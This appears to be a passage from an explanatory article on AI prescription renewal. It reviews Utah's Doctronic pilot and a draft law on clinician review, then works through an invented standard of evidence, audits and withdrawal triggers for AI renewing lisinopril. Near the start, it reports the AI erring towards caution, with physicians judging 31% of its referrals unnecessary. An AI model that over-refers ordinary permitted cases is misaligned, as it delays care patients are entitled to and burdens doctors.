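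The AI also erred towards caution. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it referred to them did not need referral, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. This might help patients, but the additional approvals would be the borderline cases, which the earlier agreement figures would not cover.

About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. State officials have since removed one drug from the list and tightened requirements on health records. The 12-month contract would have expired in October 2026 without an extension, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as still running on 1 December. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system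 to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

Utah's draft law of 24 November 2026 would set a stricter definition of review. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an output go ahead unless somebody objects would not count. By this definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would permit systems without such review, but only under a temporary state agreement that could not waive liability for malpractice.

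Fear of liability can lead people to follow an AI's advice by default, regardless of the evidence for it. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Without AI in the case, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but the share fell to 49% among people told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects to be judged more harshly for overriding an AI may follow a flag she doubts. Publishing a system's false-alarm rate would therefore help protect clinicians who have good reason to override it.

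### A worked standard for one drug

Lisinopril is a common blood pressure drug, and trials have established that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. A clinic that wants AI to help renew prescriptions for it therefore doesn't need to count strokes among its patients, provided the AI renews the drug for the same patients a doctor would.

In this invented case, a clinic must decide whether to renew lisinopril for 90 days for an adult who has taken the same dose for at least six months. The AI can recommend renewal or referral to a doctor. The clinic is so short of doctors that 100 of every 1,000 patients run out of tablets before anyone answers. The doctors make 4 unsuitable renewals per 1,000, for example when a kidney test is overdue. Patients and staff agree that an unsuitable renewal is ten times as bad as running out of tablets for a few days. They consider a few known dangers separately,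 such as pregnancy or taking sacubitril-valsartan, which can cause life-threatening throat swelling when combined with lisinopril.

If the AI only advises the doctor, the clinic can start with modest evidence. It runs the AI silently on 300 requests and compares its recommendations with those of a doctor who has the patient's notes and blood tests. It also gives its doctors practice cases with some wrong advice inserted. If the AI wrongly recommends renewal in 2% of cases and the doctors catch three-quarters of these errors, 5 per 1,000 will get through, close to the doctors' usual 4. If they catch only a quarter, 15 will get through, and the clinic should not show them the advice yet.

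If renewals go ahead unless a doctor objects within a day, the clinic needs a randomised comparison with its usual process. It hopes the AI will cut the number of patients who run out of tablets from 100 per 1,000 to 50. If one unsuitable renewal counts as much as ten patients running out, the agreed ratio, that benefit would offset up to five extra unsuitable renewals per 1,000. A non-inferiority trial with that margin would need about 2,500 requests in each group. Collecting all 5,000 would take about a year and a half at the rate Doctronic received requests in Utah. A better-staffed clinic, where the AI would prevent only 10 patients per 1,000 from running out, could accept only one extra unsuitable renewal per 1,000 and would need about 63,000 requests in each group.

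If the AI acts alone, the clinic also needs evidence about errors that could kill. It decides to accept at most one severe injury in 10,000 renewals. Showing that the AI meets this limit by counting injuries would take 30,000 renewals without a severe injury, or nearly ten years at Utah's rate, so the clinic starts with stress tests. It submits 600 realistic requests that involve a known danger, including many in which the patient doesn't mention it. If the AI refers all 600, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 200 such dangers. If 1 in 100 real requests involves such a danger, the AI would then wrongly renew fewer than 1 in 20,000 requests for that reason. Because stress tests cover only known dangers, the clinic also pools its follow-up data with other clinics using the same version, and sends the AI only a tenth of requests until the clinics have followed up 30,000 renewals in total.

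| Role of the AI | Evidence required first | What returns it to the previous role |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor weighs its advice | Silent run on 300 requests; practice cases with inserted errors | Doctors catch too few inserted errors (the clinic hides the advice) |
| Renewals go ahead unless a doctor objects | Randomised comparison of 5,000 requests, within the agreed margin | Audits find too many unsuitable renewals, or doctors stop checking |
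| It acts alone | The same comparison, 600 stress tests and 30,000 pooled renewals without a severe injury | One renewal despite a known danger, or a severe injury it probably caused |

The clinic writes down the conditions for withdrawal before it starts, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. Each month, a doctor with full records audits 200 random renewals. If the AI is still making 4 unsuitable renewals per 1,000, the doctor will find four or more in only about 1% of months. If the rate has risen to 20 per 1,000, she has about an 80% chance of finding four or more in at least one of the next two months. So four in a month is a reasonable trigger for restoring review before renewal. The clinic also restores it whenever the AI loses access to pharmacy records or blood tests.

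A new version of the AI starts again with a silent run, on the same requests as the old one. If both versions would make the same decision for every patient, the new version can take over the old one's role. If not, doctors examine the differences and review the kinds of renewals where they occur until the clinic has tested the new version on them.

The AI's permission to act alone also expires after a year, because the clinic may have hired another doctor by then. The AI would then have to do better than that doctor instead of better than a long wait.
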